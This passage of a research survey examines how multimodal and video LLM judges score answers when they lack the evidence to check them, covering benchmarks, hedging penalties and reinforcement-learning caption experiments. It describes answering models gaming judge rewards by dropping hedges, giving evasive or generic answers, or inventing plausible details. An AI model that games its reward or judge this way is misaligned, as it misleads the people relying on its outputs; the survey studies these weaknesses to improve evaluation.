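Islam and Song tested 17 judges in two conditions. In one, the judges received 128 frames from half-minute chunks that a search had picked as relevant to the question. In the other, the 128 frames were spread evenly over the whole collection. The judges also received the audio or transcript of the chunks that the frames came from.

| Judge | Retrieved frames | Evenly spaced frames |
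|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 75.4% | 71.0% |
| Qwen-3.8-Max | 73.9% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5% | 69.7% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 71.4% | 65.7% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 59.7% | 49.2% |
| InternLM-XComposer-2.5-Reward | 52.7% | 54.3% |
| VideoJudge-3B | 48.3% | 48.3% |
| VideoJudge-7B | 47.8% | 49.0% |

The last three are specialist judges, and they did no better than guessing. In Waheed and colleagues' own tests, VideoJudge-7B had picked the better answer in up to 98.6% of pairs produced by the same method as its training data, and in about 93% of a harder set on which two human annotators agreed. The amount of footage is probably not the only reason for the drop, because PlaylistEval also matches its answers closely in style and leaves out easy pairs.

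A separate experiment kept the pairs fixed and varied only the footage. Qwen-3.7-Flash scored 73.6% when the search covered just the two relevant segments, about an hour of video, and 67.5% when it covered the full 100 hours. Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite fell from 63.9% to 59.5% over the same range. Gemma-4-26B-A4B lost 3.2 points with search and 13.7 points with evenly spaced frames.

These judges therefore scored well below 93% even with only an hour of footage to search. When 128 frames are spread over an hour, they are 28 seconds apart, so a three-second event has an 11% chance of appearing in one. Letting Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite fetch its own footage from the two segments raised its score by only two points, to 65.9%. In the full collection, sharper images changed its accuracy by at most 1.3 points, and raising its reasoning budget from low to high added half a point.

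### Correct verdicts without the evidence

The scores with evenly spaced frames are surprisingly high. Gemini-3.7-Flash chose correctly in 71.0% of pairs, only 4.4 points below its score with retrieved frames. But the evenly spaced frames are 47 minutes apart, and the footage cited for each question totals 2 to 15 minutes, so the frames include any of it at best about a third of the time. The deciding detail may be on screen for only a few seconds of that footage. In most of the pairs it judged correctly, the model must have relied on something other than the deciding moment.

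The wording of the answers may have helped the judges. Islam and Song checked for this by asking two models to rank all five versions without the video, but they rejected a set only if both models got the complete order right. There are 120 possible orders, so a model could usually tell the better of two answers from the text and still fail to rank all five. Length is also a small clue, because the longer answer is the right choice in only 41.7% of pairs. A judge that always picked the shorter one could score up to 58%.

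Judges may also be using context. A frame from a different episode can show what a recurring room or presenter looks like, which makes some invented details less believable. Still, removing the frames altogether lowered judges' performance by only 2 to 7 points, the same range as removing the transcript, even though the benchmark's errors are all supposed to be visual.

These results suggest that strong judges give more credit to undetermined claims that sound likely, whereas the simple model of default credit assumed that all undetermined claims get the same credit. Favoring likely-sounding claims works on PlaylistEval if the more accurate version usually sounds more likely. It would be less reliable in training, where the answering model could raise its reward by inventing details that sound right.

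### The audit of 100 errors

Islam and Song inspected 100 pairs that their four strongest judges had got wrong, and looked for the point at which each judgment failed.

| Cause | Share of errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The search missed the relevant footage | About 61% | The question linked a number on a cheque to a vote count on a scoreboard, and the judges received neither. |
| The search found the right 30 seconds, but the frames missed the moment | About 15% | No frame caught an on-screen label reading "spiny dogfish". |
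| The judge had the evidence but reasoned badly | About 16% | All four judges preferred an answer describing a plant and a child that were not in the sequence. |
| The judge misread a frame | About 6% | Judges misread a thermometer showing 164. |

They attribute the remaining 2% to mistakes in the benchmark's own ratings. So in roughly three quarters of the errors, the judge never received the deciding evidence. In the dogfish example, all four judges relied instead on the transcript, which named a different species in an unrelated passage.

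Frame sampling causes errors even after a successful search because each 30-second chunk supplies only two frames, which can easily miss a brief event.

The audit covers only wrong verdicts, so it doesn't show how often a judge was right without the evidence, but a rough estimate is possible. Gemini-3.7-Flash got 24.6% of pairs wrong, and if 76% of those errors involved missing evidence, they make up about 19% of all pairs. Its 29% error rate with evenly spaced frames is a reasonable estimate of how often it errs when it has almost no evidence. At that rate, the evidence would have to be missing in about 65% of all pairs to produce that many errors, and the judge would have chosen correctly in most of those pairs.

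The search results are consistent with this estimate. The best retriever ranked both relevant segments in its top ten for 37.9% of questions, and at least one for 79.0%. These figures overstate what the judge received, because a segment lasts 10 to 30 minutes and the deciding moment may be anywhere in it. A correct verdict on PlaylistEval is therefore weak evidence that the judge checked the claim against the footage.

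### More frames on shorter videos

A judge can see most of what happens in a shorter video. *VideoRewardBench* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 judges on 1,563 answer pairs about videos of up to ten minutes. About 60% of the videos last a minute or less. It also tested six of the judges with 1 to 64 frames per video.

LLaVA-Critic-72B, a specialist judge, improved most clearly, from 52.0% with one frame to 63.0% with 64. Two general-purpose Qwen2.5-VL models improved less. MM-RLHF-Reward, which writes a critique before giving a score, got slightly worse at first and then levelled off. On safety questions, Qwen2.5-VL-72B dropped 6 points as the number of frames increased from 2 to 64.

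Sixty-four frames are about nine seconds apart in a ten-minute video and one second apart in a one-minute video. At that density, LLaVA-Critic-72B was still wrong in more than a third of pairs. Missing footage can't explain most of those errors, so extra frames help only if the judge can use them.

Newer models have done somewhat better on the same benchmark. Yang and colleagues report 68.2% for GPT-5, averaged over the benchmark's categories. On their own video benchmark, judges had to pick the best of four model-written answers that people had ranked. No judge got more than 51% right, where guessing would get 25%.

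When Waheed and colleagues raised the maximum number of frames VideoJudge could see, its ratings became more accurate up to about 120 frames and then stopped improving. They conclude that this is enough to capture most of the relevant evidence. But VideoJudge samples one frame per second, so a two-minute video yields only 120 frames, and the plateau may only reflect the length of the test videos. On LongVideoBench, which has longer videos, VideoJudge-7B rated the correct option above a wrong one in about 66% of comparisons. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a larger model not trained as a judge, did so in 73%.

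### Long videos in VURB

Wei and colleagues designed their benchmark, VURB, to include long videos. Of its 2,100 pairs, 445 concern videos lasting from tens of minutes to about an hour. Each answer contains a long chain of reasoning, and the better answer in each pair is the one with the correct conclusion. Frame limits differ widely between judges.

| Judge | Maximum frames | General videos | Long videos |
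|---|---|---|---|
| Seed1.6-VL-Thinking | 240 | 61.6% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 62.6% | 63.0% |
| Qwen3VL-Plus | 120 | 56.5% | 62.7% |
| VideoDRM | 180 in training | 65.6% | 62.2% |
| VideoGRM | 180 in training | 54.7% | 61.8% |
| InternVL-3.5-8B | 12 | 50.1% | 55.6% |

Even with only 16 frames, GPT-5.2 did about as well on long videos as on general ones, and most of the other judges did better on the long ones. This suggests that missing footage isn't the main difficulty, since it should make long videos harder to judge, especially with so few frames. But the questions in the two groups come from different sources, so the long-video group may be easier to judge for other reasons. A judge may also notice bad reasoning in an answer without having seen the footage it describes.

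A video judge can also become more accurate without seeing more of the video. Trained on 35,000 pairs of answers about videos, VideoDRM scored 51.7% on long videos, close to guessing. When Wei and colleagues added 210,000 pairs of answers about images to the training data, its score rose to 62.2%. VideoDRM saw no more frames of the test videos than before, so the 10.5-point gain came from better use of the frames or better judgment of the text.

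VideoDRM is useful despite its limited accuracy. Wei and colleagues had a model write eight answers to each question in Video-Holmes, a test of reasoning about video, and used VideoDRM to choose one. The chosen answer was correct 63.5% of the time, compared with 44.7% without selection. These figures exclude questions whose answers were all right or all wrong.

### What a forced choice hides

In both PlaylistEval and VURB, the judge has to pick a winner even when its frames don't show enough to decide. PlaylistEval's prompt allows neither ties nor refusals. A reply that still gives no verdict gets the same credit as a guess.

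Reversing the order of the two answers reveals some of this hidden uncertainty. It changed Gemini-3.7-Flash's choice in 21.6% of PlaylistEval pairs and Gemma-4-26B-A4B's in 49.1%. Gemini was right in both orders for only 65.2% of pairs, about ten points below its reported accuracy.

VURB controls for answer order by running each judge eight times, with the answers in random order, and requiring more than four correct votes. A four–four split is the closest a judge can come to "cannot tell", and VURB counts it as an error. A judge that chose at random each time would therefore score about 36%, not 50%. VideoDRM scores each answer separately, so it needs no repeated votes, and random scores would give it 50%. Its overall lead over GPT-5.2, 63.8% to 62.9%, therefore doesn't show that it is the better judge.

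Forced choice between two specific answers also hides u, the default credit a judge gives to a claim it cannot check. If each answer makes ten claims and the judge's frames settle two in each, the other eight earn 8u in both answers, so u does not affect which one wins. A judge that treats every unseen claim as false would choose the same answer as one that treats every unseen claim as true. If one of the answers is replaced with a generic statement that the frames support, the result depends on u.

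PlaylistEval's prompt is close to the strict default, since judges must treat an assertion as unsupported if the frames do not show it. This rule counts against both answers when they are equally specific, but it would count mainly against the specific answer when the other is generic. Judges must also mark down vague content, but accuracy has the most weight if the criteria conflict. A judge that followed these instructions closely might well choose the generic answer whenever it lacked the deciding frame.

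The benchmark cannot test this prediction, because its wrong answers are never vague. Islam and Song told the model that wrote them to keep the original's length and confident tone, and to avoid phrases such as "The video does not show". VURB pairs only answers whose lengths differ by less than 25%. A long answer can still be vague, but most of VURB's questions are multiple choice, so both answers usually name a definite option.

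Without these controls, a judge could score well by preferring longer or more confident answers. But the controls also remove most of the variation that a test of vagueness would need.

### Tests that include a vague answer or an abstention

VideoRewardBench comes closer, because 283 of its pairs contain open-ended descriptions written by different models, and human annotators chose the better one in each pair. In a published example, the preferred answer describes a police SUV that turns on its lights and siren and drives through a junction. The rejected answer never mentions the police vehicle and mostly lists details that would fit many dashcam videos, such as lanes of traffic, a clear sky, trees and buildings.

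This pair almost exactly matches a specific answer against a generic one, and the annotators preferred the specific one. But Zhang and colleagues do not label pairs by how specific the answers are, so their scores cannot show whether judges make more mistakes in favour of vague answers. Their experiment with frame counts could test this if they reported results for such pairs separately. A judge would show the predicted effect if it chose the answer about the police SUV when given 64 frames and the answer about the traffic when given one.

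The benchmark also contains refusals, but the reason for them is different. In its published safety example, the better response declines to explain how to build a device shown in the video because the request may be harmful. A judge can recognize the possible harm without deciding whether the footage contains enough evidence.

Text benchmarks include abstention for lack of evidence. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) reports results on ContextualJudgeBench, in which judges compare answers based on a supplied text. Most open and specialist judges scored only slightly above chance overall. They often preferred an attempted answer to an abstention even when the text did not contain enough information. Many also favoured shorter answers, which lowered their accuracy when the more complete answer was better.

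The first bias would encourage an answering model to guess, and the second could encourage it to leave out detail. Training with DPO on pairs that included this kind of comparison improved most categories of judgment, so neither bias seems permanent.

The task would be harder for a video judge than for the text judge, which has the whole document and can, in principle, confirm that the answer isn't there. A video judge with 128 frames from 100 hours of footage can confirm only that those frames lack the answer.

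## Tests of verdicts on single claims and hedged wording

A judge that rules on one claim at a time has to accept or reject each claim, even when the frames it saw neither support nor contradict it. Its verdicts over many such claims show whether it accepts or rejects them by default. Comparing two equally specific answers doesn't reveal this default, because it affects both answers equally.

### True and altered answers, judged separately

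*Can We Trust Video Hallucination Detectors?* (Chen, Mahmood and Dras, 2026) introduces VidHalLoc, a benchmark of 2,000 samples from 1,090 videos. Each sample has a question, a true answer and an altered answer that differs in one detail. In one sample, the true answer has a group of people riding horses through shallow sea water, and the altered answer has them leading the horses. The judge sees only one answer at a time and has to accept or reject it. General-purpose models get the strict default as an explicit instruction to reject an answer if the video doesn't contain enough evidence to support it fully.

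Chen and colleagues ran 15 systems on 800 of the samples. The last two columns below, calculated from their figures, show how often a system gave both versions the same verdict.

| System | Accepts true answer | Rejects altered answer | Right on both | Rejects both | Accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 98.3% | 84.6% | 83.6% | 1.0% | 14.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 95.5% | 84.5% | 81.0% | 3.5% | 14.5% |
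| GPT-5 | 83.6% | 92.8% | 79.5% | 13.3% | 4.1% |
| Gemma-4 12B | 55.9% | 94.9% | 52.6% | 42.3% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 98.1% | 48.0% | 46.8% | 1.3% | 51.4% |
| FIFA | 44.3% | 88.9% | 34.6% | 54.3% | 9.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 72.4% | 25.6% | 2.1% | 23.5% | 70.3% |

Gemma-4 12B rejects nearly all the altered answers, but also 44% of the true ones. Qwen3-Omni, given the same instruction to reject unsupported claims, accepts almost every true answer and more than half of the altered ones. So the instruction alone does not make a judge strict.

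FIFA, a dedicated checker that splits an answer into small facts and verifies each one, is stricter still, partly because of the cutoff applied to its score. Chen and colleagues counted a score of 0.8 or more as acceptance because that value worked best on 100 separate samples.

Strict and permissive judges can be equally good at telling true answers from false ones. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, separate the two qualities with formulas from signal detection theory:

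discrimination = z(share of false answers rejected) − z(share of true answers rejected)

lean = ½ [z(share of false answers rejected) + z(share of true answers rejected)]

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A positive lean means the judge tends to reject claims, and a negative lean means it tends to accept them. On VidHalLoc, discrimination is 1.8 for Gemma-4 12B and 2.0 for Qwen3-Omni, but their leans are +0.7 and −1.1. A developer who swapped one for the other as a source of rewards would get about the same ability to spot errors, but would give the answering model very different incentives to be specific.

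### Short clips and the details that frames show badly

VidHalLoc's videos average between 49 and 61 seconds, depending on the type of error. Most of the open models received 32 frames, or about one every second and a half, and the commercial models received one per second. Few of the moments needed to check a claim can have fallen entirely between frames. The results therefore mostly measure which verdict a judge tends to give when it finds a claim hard to check, rather than what it does when the footage is missing.

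Still, some details are harder to read from frames than others. Chen and colleagues distinguish static details, such as objects, colours, counts and positions, from dynamic ones, meaning actions, the order of events and camera movements, which a single still rarely settles. From the gaps they report between the two groups, the rates for each group are:

| System | True static accepted | True dynamic accepted | Altered static rejected | Altered dynamic rejected |
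|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 12B | 68% | 36% | 95% | 95% |
| FIFA | 54% | 29% | 87% | 91% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | 75% | 97% | 86% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 98% | 98% | 95% | 67% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 99% | 97% | 54% | 38% |

The strict judges reject many more true claims when the detail is dynamic, and the permissive judges accept many more false ones. Each judge relies more on its default verdict as the frames become less informative. The effect would probably be stronger in an hour-long video where the frames miss the moment, though Chen and colleagues did not test long recordings.

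Even Gemini-3-Flash, the most accurate system, accepted a third of the altered dynamic claims despite the instruction. It may have failed to follow the instruction, or it may have misread the footage, for example by mistaking a pan for a zoom in. An accept-or-reject verdict doesn't show which happened. Misreading would be harder to fix with a prompt, because a rule about insufficient evidence doesn't help when the judge has wrongly detected evidence for the claim.

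FIFA's scores show the effect of the cutoff more directly. FIFA scored the true answer higher in 61% of all pairs, the altered answer higher in 11%, and both the same in 28%. Among dynamic pairs, 45% were tied. After the cutoff, the verdicts favoured the true answer in 35% of all pairs and the altered one in 1.5%, and the rest got identical verdicts. Since GRPO learns from differences between scores, a developer using FIFA for training would lose much of its useful information by converting its scores to accept or reject, although the raw scores also favour the altered answer more often than the verdicts do.

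### Removing the evidence altogether

A more direct way to find a judge's default is to remove the evidence and see what score the judge still gives. Lee, Park and Im (2026) did this with still images in *MM-JudgeBias*. They had 26 models score responses to questions about an image on a scale of 1 to 10, and then replaced the image with a black one. The questions were written to require the image, so a judge shown the black image could not confirm what the response described.

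They divided the drop in score by the largest possible drop. If y is the score with the image and ŷ the score without it, the result is (y − ŷ)/(y − 1), or zero if the score rose. It would be near 1 for a strict judge and near 0 for a permissive one. In another condition, they replaced the image with an unrelated one, which often contradicts the response rather than just failing to support it.

| Judge | Drop with a black image | Drop with an unrelated image |
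|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Claude-Opus-4.5, with reasoning | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Average of all judges | 0.29 | 0.52 |

At these rates, a response that scored 9 out of 10 with its image would score about 8.6 from GPT-4.1 mini without the image, and about 1.7 from Gemini-3-Pro. Most of the judges were much closer to GPT-4.1 mini. Their scores also fell more for contradictions than for missing evidence, and undetermined claims about a long video are cases of missing evidence.

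Lee and colleagues tested whether the judges gave high scores only because they had to give some score. When three of the judges could answer "N/A" instead, they did so for 6.5% to 26.1% of samples, although five of the benchmark's nine kinds of change removed or contradicted the evidence.

These drops are probably too optimistic for video, because a black image makes it obvious that something is missing. A video judge given frames from 41:00 and 41:20 sees an ordinary office in both and has to infer that the twenty seconds between them matter.

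The two benchmarks also suggest that a judge's default depends on the setting. GPT-5 leaned towards rejection on VidHalLoc, where it was told to reject unsupported answers, but GPT-5.1 kept most of its score when the image was removed. Gemini-3-Flash leaned towards acceptance on VidHalLoc, but Gemini-3-Pro came closest to the strict default with a black image. The models and tasks differ, so the comparison is loose. A developer who needs u for a particular judge should measure it with the same prompt, frame budget and type of answer as the training run.

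### Supporting detail that raises the default

Cai and colleagues show that the explanation given with an answer can make a judge rate the answer more favorably. They kept the image, the question and the proposed answer fixed, and changed only the explanation. They tested 14 judges on medical images, charts and pictures that tend to cause hallucinations.

With no explanation, the judges rejected an average of 42.4% of the wrong answers and 23.3% of the right ones. Adding an ordinary, plausible-sounding explanation lowered the rejection of wrong answers by 12.7 percentage points, and adding step-by-step reasoning lowered it by 13.8. Explanations written with deliberate persuasion techniques were no more effective, lowering it by 12.5 points. The rejection of right answers fell by almost as much, between 10.7 and 11.6 points. The explanations therefore mostly made the judges more likely to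 accept any answer, and hardly changed how well they told right answers from wrong ones.

Overall accuracy concealed this. It fell by less than two points, because the judges accepted more right answers as well as more wrong ones.

The effect varied widely between judges. Qwen3-VL-8B rejected 40.6% of wrong answers on their own, but only 12.5% when they came with step-by-step reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5% of wrong answers on their own and slightly more when they came with explanations. Even when a judge had called wrong answers "definitely incorrect", it accepted between 36% and 39% of them once a plausible explanation was added.

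Cai and colleagues also tested empty explanations, which had the form of a justification but no content specific to the question. These moved the judges slightly towards rejection, and explanations borrowed from another question moved them strongly in the same direction. The judges gave extra credit for specific details that supported the answer, not just for more text.

This result counts against the simple idea that judges like generic text. It suggests that a permissive video judge would most reward elaborate fabrications, such as "the woman in the red coat looks towards the door, crosses to the desk and slips the blue folder under her arm". However, the empty explanations accompanied specific answers, so the result shows that padding earns no credit but doesn't test whether a broad answer would score badly. The judges could also see the image throughout.

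### Three ways to verify the same forty claims

A developer can change a judge's default by changing how it reaches a verdict. *Catching Hallucinated Citations in Video-LLM Question Answering* (Kumar, 2026) compared three designs on the same claims. A small language model answered 12 questions about one film, the ten-minute animation *Big Buck Bunny*, using captions of frames taken every five seconds. It produced 40 claims, each citing a time in the film. Of these, 19 answered ordinary factual questions, 14 answered questions with a false premise, such as the colour of a car in a film with no car, and 7 answered questions about the beginning or end.

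In the simplest design, a small vision model received a claim and the cited frame, and had to say whether the frame supported the claim. It approved all 40 claims. It even confirmed that the car was blue, and the reasons it gave mostly repeated the claims.

Kumar then split the task between two models. The vision model described the frame without seeing the claim, and a language model judged whether the description supported it. With a strict prompt, the language model rejected all 40 claims, including one that said "squirrel" where the description said "squirrel character". With a prompt that asked it to tolerate paraphrase, it accepted all 40. The frames and claims were the same in both runs, so the prompt wording alone changed the verdicts.

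The last design kept the blind description but replaced the language model with a small model trained for natural language inference. Such a model takes two texts and labels the second as entailed by the first, contradicted by it, or neutral if it is neither. These labels correspond closely to supported, contradicted and undetermined. The pipeline checked the cited frame and, if necessary, its neighbours, and passed a claim only if one of the descriptions entailed it.

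| Claims about | Number | Entailed | Contradicted | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The film's actual content | 19 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| A false premise | 14 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| The beginning or end | 7 | 6 | 0 | 1 |

This verifier caught 11 of the 14 claims on false-premise questions without flagging any of the 19 factual ones. Seven of the 11 were neutral, meaning that the descriptions neither supported nor contradicted them. Had Kumar treated neutral claims as acceptable, the verifier would have caught only four.

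The strict default did almost no harm here because the answering model had worked from captions of the same sampled frames that the verifier saw, so the evidence for a true claim was nearly always in view. If the answering model had watched the whole film and the verifier had seen one frame a minute, the verifier would have marked many true claims neutral too.

The three false-premise claims that passed were true but evasive. When asked who the human character was, the answering model replied that the character was peeking out from behind a rock, which described something in the frame but avoided saying that the film has no human character. The claims about the beginning and end had a similar weakness. The search often returned a frame from the wrong part of the film, and the answering model described that frame correctly. The verifier checked only whether a claim was true of a frame, not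 whether it answered the question.

An answering model that cannot answer a question can still pass such a verifier by saying something safe about what is visible. But three claims only illustrate this. The study is small, with one film, 40 claims and models of two or three billion parameters. One of its summary tables also lists a 68% flag rate for the entailment verifier, which doesn't match the 12 flagged claims in the study's breakdown.

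### What happens when the answer says "I'm not sure"

Evasive claims contain less information about the footage, while hedged claims keep the content but express less certainty. Text benchmarks show that many judges penalize hedging.

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, an early test of whether hedged wording affects a judge's verdicts. Its question-answering part uses 2,000 answers that people had already marked as right or wrong. GPT-4o rewrote each answer to express either confidence ("I am confident that") or doubt ("I'm not sure, but"), and human annotators checked the results. The facts in each answer stayed the same, and the judge also received the correct answer, so a hedge gave it no reason to change its verdict.

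For correct answers written by GPT-4, the judges agreed that the answer was correct at these rates:

| Judge | No marker | Confident | Doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |

Expressions of doubt lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 19 percentage points and Llama-3-8B's by 47, while GPT-4-turbo became slightly more generous. Human judges' accuracy barely changed. On a sample of 100 answers, it was 87.3% without such expressions and 87.0% with them. Some of the expressions were strong, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", and a judge might reasonably mistake such an opening for a refusal, though the people who read the same kinds of answers didn't.

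The other part of EMBER has no reference answers. It consists of 823 pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer to the same instruction. When only the right answer expressed doubt, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 93.3% to 88.3%. Llama-3-70B's fell from 88.5% to 72.0%, and Llama-3-8B's from 77.0% to 46.8%, which is worse than guessing.

In a further experiment, neither answer was guaranteed to be right. Llama-3-70B compared the outputs of a stronger and a weaker GPT model and preferred the stronger model's 58.6% of the time. This fell to 22.8% when the stronger model's outputs contained expressions of doubt. Hedges affected this judge least when it had the correct answer to check against. A video judge that lacks the deciding frames cannot make that check, so hedges might affect it more. However, GPT-4o penalized hedges more when it had the correct answer.

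These judges are now old, but newer reward models have the same bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, four of them close to the best available on a leading benchmark. They compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X" on questions about mathematics, general knowledge and common sense. The reward models had no reference answer. Fein and colleagues argue that a capable reward model should rank the possibilities in this order:

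correct and direct ≥ correct and hedged ≥ wrong and hedged ≥ wrong and direct

All five models reversed the end of this order, ranking a wrong answer stated flatly above the same answer with a hedge. When only the correct answer contained a hedge, accuracy at choosing it fell by an average of 22.6%. Training an answering model on such scores would reward it for dropping hedges, most of all from wrong answers.

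The bias turned out to be fairly easy to reduce. Fein and colleagues recorded the reward models' internal activations for hedged and direct versions of the same answers, and subtracted one average from the other. This gave a direction p that roughly represents hedging. They then removed that component from each new activation h before the model computed its score:

h_new = h − (p · h) p

After this change, the reward models preferred the direct version on questions where they had originally ranked the answers correctly and the hedged version where they had ranked them wrongly, which is close to what a judge should do. Their average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark for reward models, stayed at 70.1%.

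All these tests of hedging use text. *MM-JudgeBias* and Cai and colleagues' benchmark test multimodal judges but do not vary hedges, and the answers in VidHalLoc are not hedged. The claim that a video judge would mark down "possibly" is therefore an inference from text judges, though many video judges are built on similar language models.

### How much a hedge can tell a judge

Judges seem to understand the hedges they punish. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) asked Llama-4-Maverick to judge from a statement's hedging words how likely the speaker thought it was to be true. The model consistently gave higher probabilities for "almost certain" than for "unlikely" or "probably not". A judge can correctly recognize how much doubt an answer expresses and still lower the score for any doubt.

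A judge without evidence might have some reason to do so if models hedge mainly when they are likely to be wrong. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) studied how well hedges track a model's own confidence. They estimated this confidence by sampling more responses to the same question and counting how many did not contradict the original sentence. They then averaged the estimates over all the sentences in which a model used a particular phrase, for 13 models and 11 datasets.

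Within one dataset, these averages predicted the model's confidence in new sentences with a typical error between 0.08 and 0.16, on a scale from 0 to 1. On a different dataset, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. Much of the apparent consistency in how models ranked their phrases across datasets came from including sentences with no hedge. For Qwen3-32B, the rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 when unhedged sentences were excluded.

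The presence of a hedge therefore gives a judge some information, but the choice between "probably" and "possibly" gives it little. This could justify a small discount for hedged claims when the judge has no other evidence, but not GPT-4o's behaviour in EMBER, where the judge had the correct answer, or a preference for unhedged wrong answers over hedged ones.

### Why "possibly" can cost more than saying little

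An answering model that is uncertain about the folder can weaken its claim in its wording, by adding "possibly", or in its content, by saying only that people move around an office. A judge that scored only how likely the claim is to be true would not penalize either change. The judges in the hedging tests, however, treat doubtful wording itself as a defect.

A generic answer such as "people move around an office" contains no hedge. Suppose a judge gives a specific claim a 0.5 chance of being true because it hasn't seen the frames that would settle it, and deducts 0.1 for a hedge. The specific claim scores 0.5, its hedged version 0.4 and the generic answer close to 1. A judge with no preference for vague answers would still produce this order if it scored support and confident wording but ignored how much information an answer gives.

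Hedges are also easier to detect than generic answers. A hedge is usually one of a few familiar phrases, which may be why Fein and colleagues could reduce the bias by removing a single direction. Generic answers have no such fixed phrases, so a judge can only notice that "people move around an office" is too generic by considering what a better answer would have included. It may have no frames that show this.

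EMBER and Fein and colleagues measured the penalty for hedges directly, but the evidence that judges reward broad claims is less direct. It rests on the logic of entailment, text metrics that repetitive and obvious statements can satisfy, and Kumar's three evasive answers. A judge's instructions can also reduce that reward. VidHalLoc's prompt tells judges to reject incomplete or irrelevant answers, which should rule out many generic replies to its questions. But the request in its captioning samples is for any one fact that the video directly shows, and "people move around an office" would fully satisfy it.

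Removing the penalty for hedges would not make a judge with few frames reliable. Under a common alternative, the quadratic score, a claim whose wording conveys confidence s earns 1 − (1 − s)² if it is true and 1 − s² if it is false. If a judge that lacks the deciding frames gives the claim a 0.5 chance of being true and averages the two results accordingly, a flat claim (s = 1) earns 0.5 and an even-handed hedge (s = 0.5) earns 0.75. The hedge is no longer penalized, but the generic answer still earns close to 1.

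But suppose the answering model's footage leaves no doubt that the woman took the folder. With 15% coverage by the judge, a flat claim still averages only about 0.58, while a hedge such as "possibly" scores 0.75 whether or not the judge sees the moment. Hedging about this clearly visible event scores higher on average until the judge's coverage reaches 50%.

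## Training experiments: what models learn to say

A judge's scores affect an answering model only through the answers the model produces during training. Several experiments have trained captioning models on different rewards and recorded how their captions changed. The most useful comparison here uses still images. Its judge always received the whole image, so any shift towards less informative captions must have a cause other than missing evidence.

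### Saying less with the whole image in view

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) compares four rewards for long image captions. The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, on captions that Gemini-3-Pro had written for two million images. They then trained copies of it with GRPO on 10,000 images, sampling eight captions per image and using Gemini-3-Pro as the judge. The copies differed only in the reward.

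Two of the rewards were holistic, meaning the judge gave each caption a single score from 0 to 10. In one version the judge had the image and a reference caption by Gemini-3-Pro, and in the other it had only the image. Under both prompts, the judge had to consider accuracy and coverage of the important content, mark down hedging when the image was clear, and penalize false details more than omissions.

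Both holistic rewards rose quickly during training, and false details became rarer. But the model also learned to raise its score by writing much shorter captions that left out more facts, especially when the judge had no reference caption.

The loss of detail also appears on Capability, a public captioning benchmark that scores both correctness and thoroughness:

| Reward | Object categories | Object counts | Average of nine categories |
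|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned model) | 81.2 | 44.1 | 69.5 |
| Holistic, with reference | 79.8 | 37.0 | 67.9 |
| Holistic, without reference | 74.8 | 31.1 | 65.8 |
| Claim differences, relative | 82.8 | 49.8 | 71.5 |
| Claim differences, actor-only | 79.5 | 45.6 | 69.3 |

Without a reference, the score for object counts fell by 13 points, more than in any other category. A count is easy to get wrong, and a vague phrase like "several chairs" avoids that risk. Descriptions of the camera angle improved a little under both holistic rewards, so the model did not lose every kind of detail.

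The judge rewarded omissions even though it had the full image, probably in part because it was instructed to penalize false details more heavily. Omissions also seem to be harder to notice. The researchers had Gemini-3-Pro check one trained model's captions of 160 images, with and without access to a human-written caption. With the human caption, it found an average of 1.52 false details and 0.80 missing facts per caption. Without it, it found 36% fewer false details (0.97) and 45% fewer missing facts (0.44). Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5.2 also agreed less about omissions (rank correlation of 0.33) than about false details (0.54).

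A judge can check a false detail by looking for it in the image, but to find an omission, it has to identify something the caption could have mentioned and didn't. So if a video model becomes brief or generic after training on a judge's scores, the frames the judge did not see may have had nothing to do with the change.

### Scoring the differences between two captions

The other two rewards in *ClaimDiff-RL* break the judgment into smaller steps. The judge lists the differences between the model's caption and the reference caption, checks each one against the image, and records any errors in either caption. It uses the reference only to identify what to check, and can find the reference wrong.

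Each error has a weight. A false detail normally counts 1.6, an omission 1.25 and an error of style 1. If D is the number of differences and E the weighted errors in the model's caption, the "actor-only" reward is:

reward = 1 − E / (1.6 × D)

Suppose the judge finds five differences, and the model's caption has one false detail and one omission. Then E is 2.85 and the reward is 0.64. The "relative" reward also takes account of the weighted errors in the reference, E_ref:

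reward = ½ − ½ × (E − E_ref) / (1.6 × D)

The researchers keep the fraction between −1 and 1. If the reference in the example has one false detail, the relative reward is 0.42.

Neither reward shortened captions as severely as the holistic scores did. Under the relative reward, captions stayed longest and missing facts stayed low. Under the actor-only reward, false details fell steadily without a large increase in missing facts.

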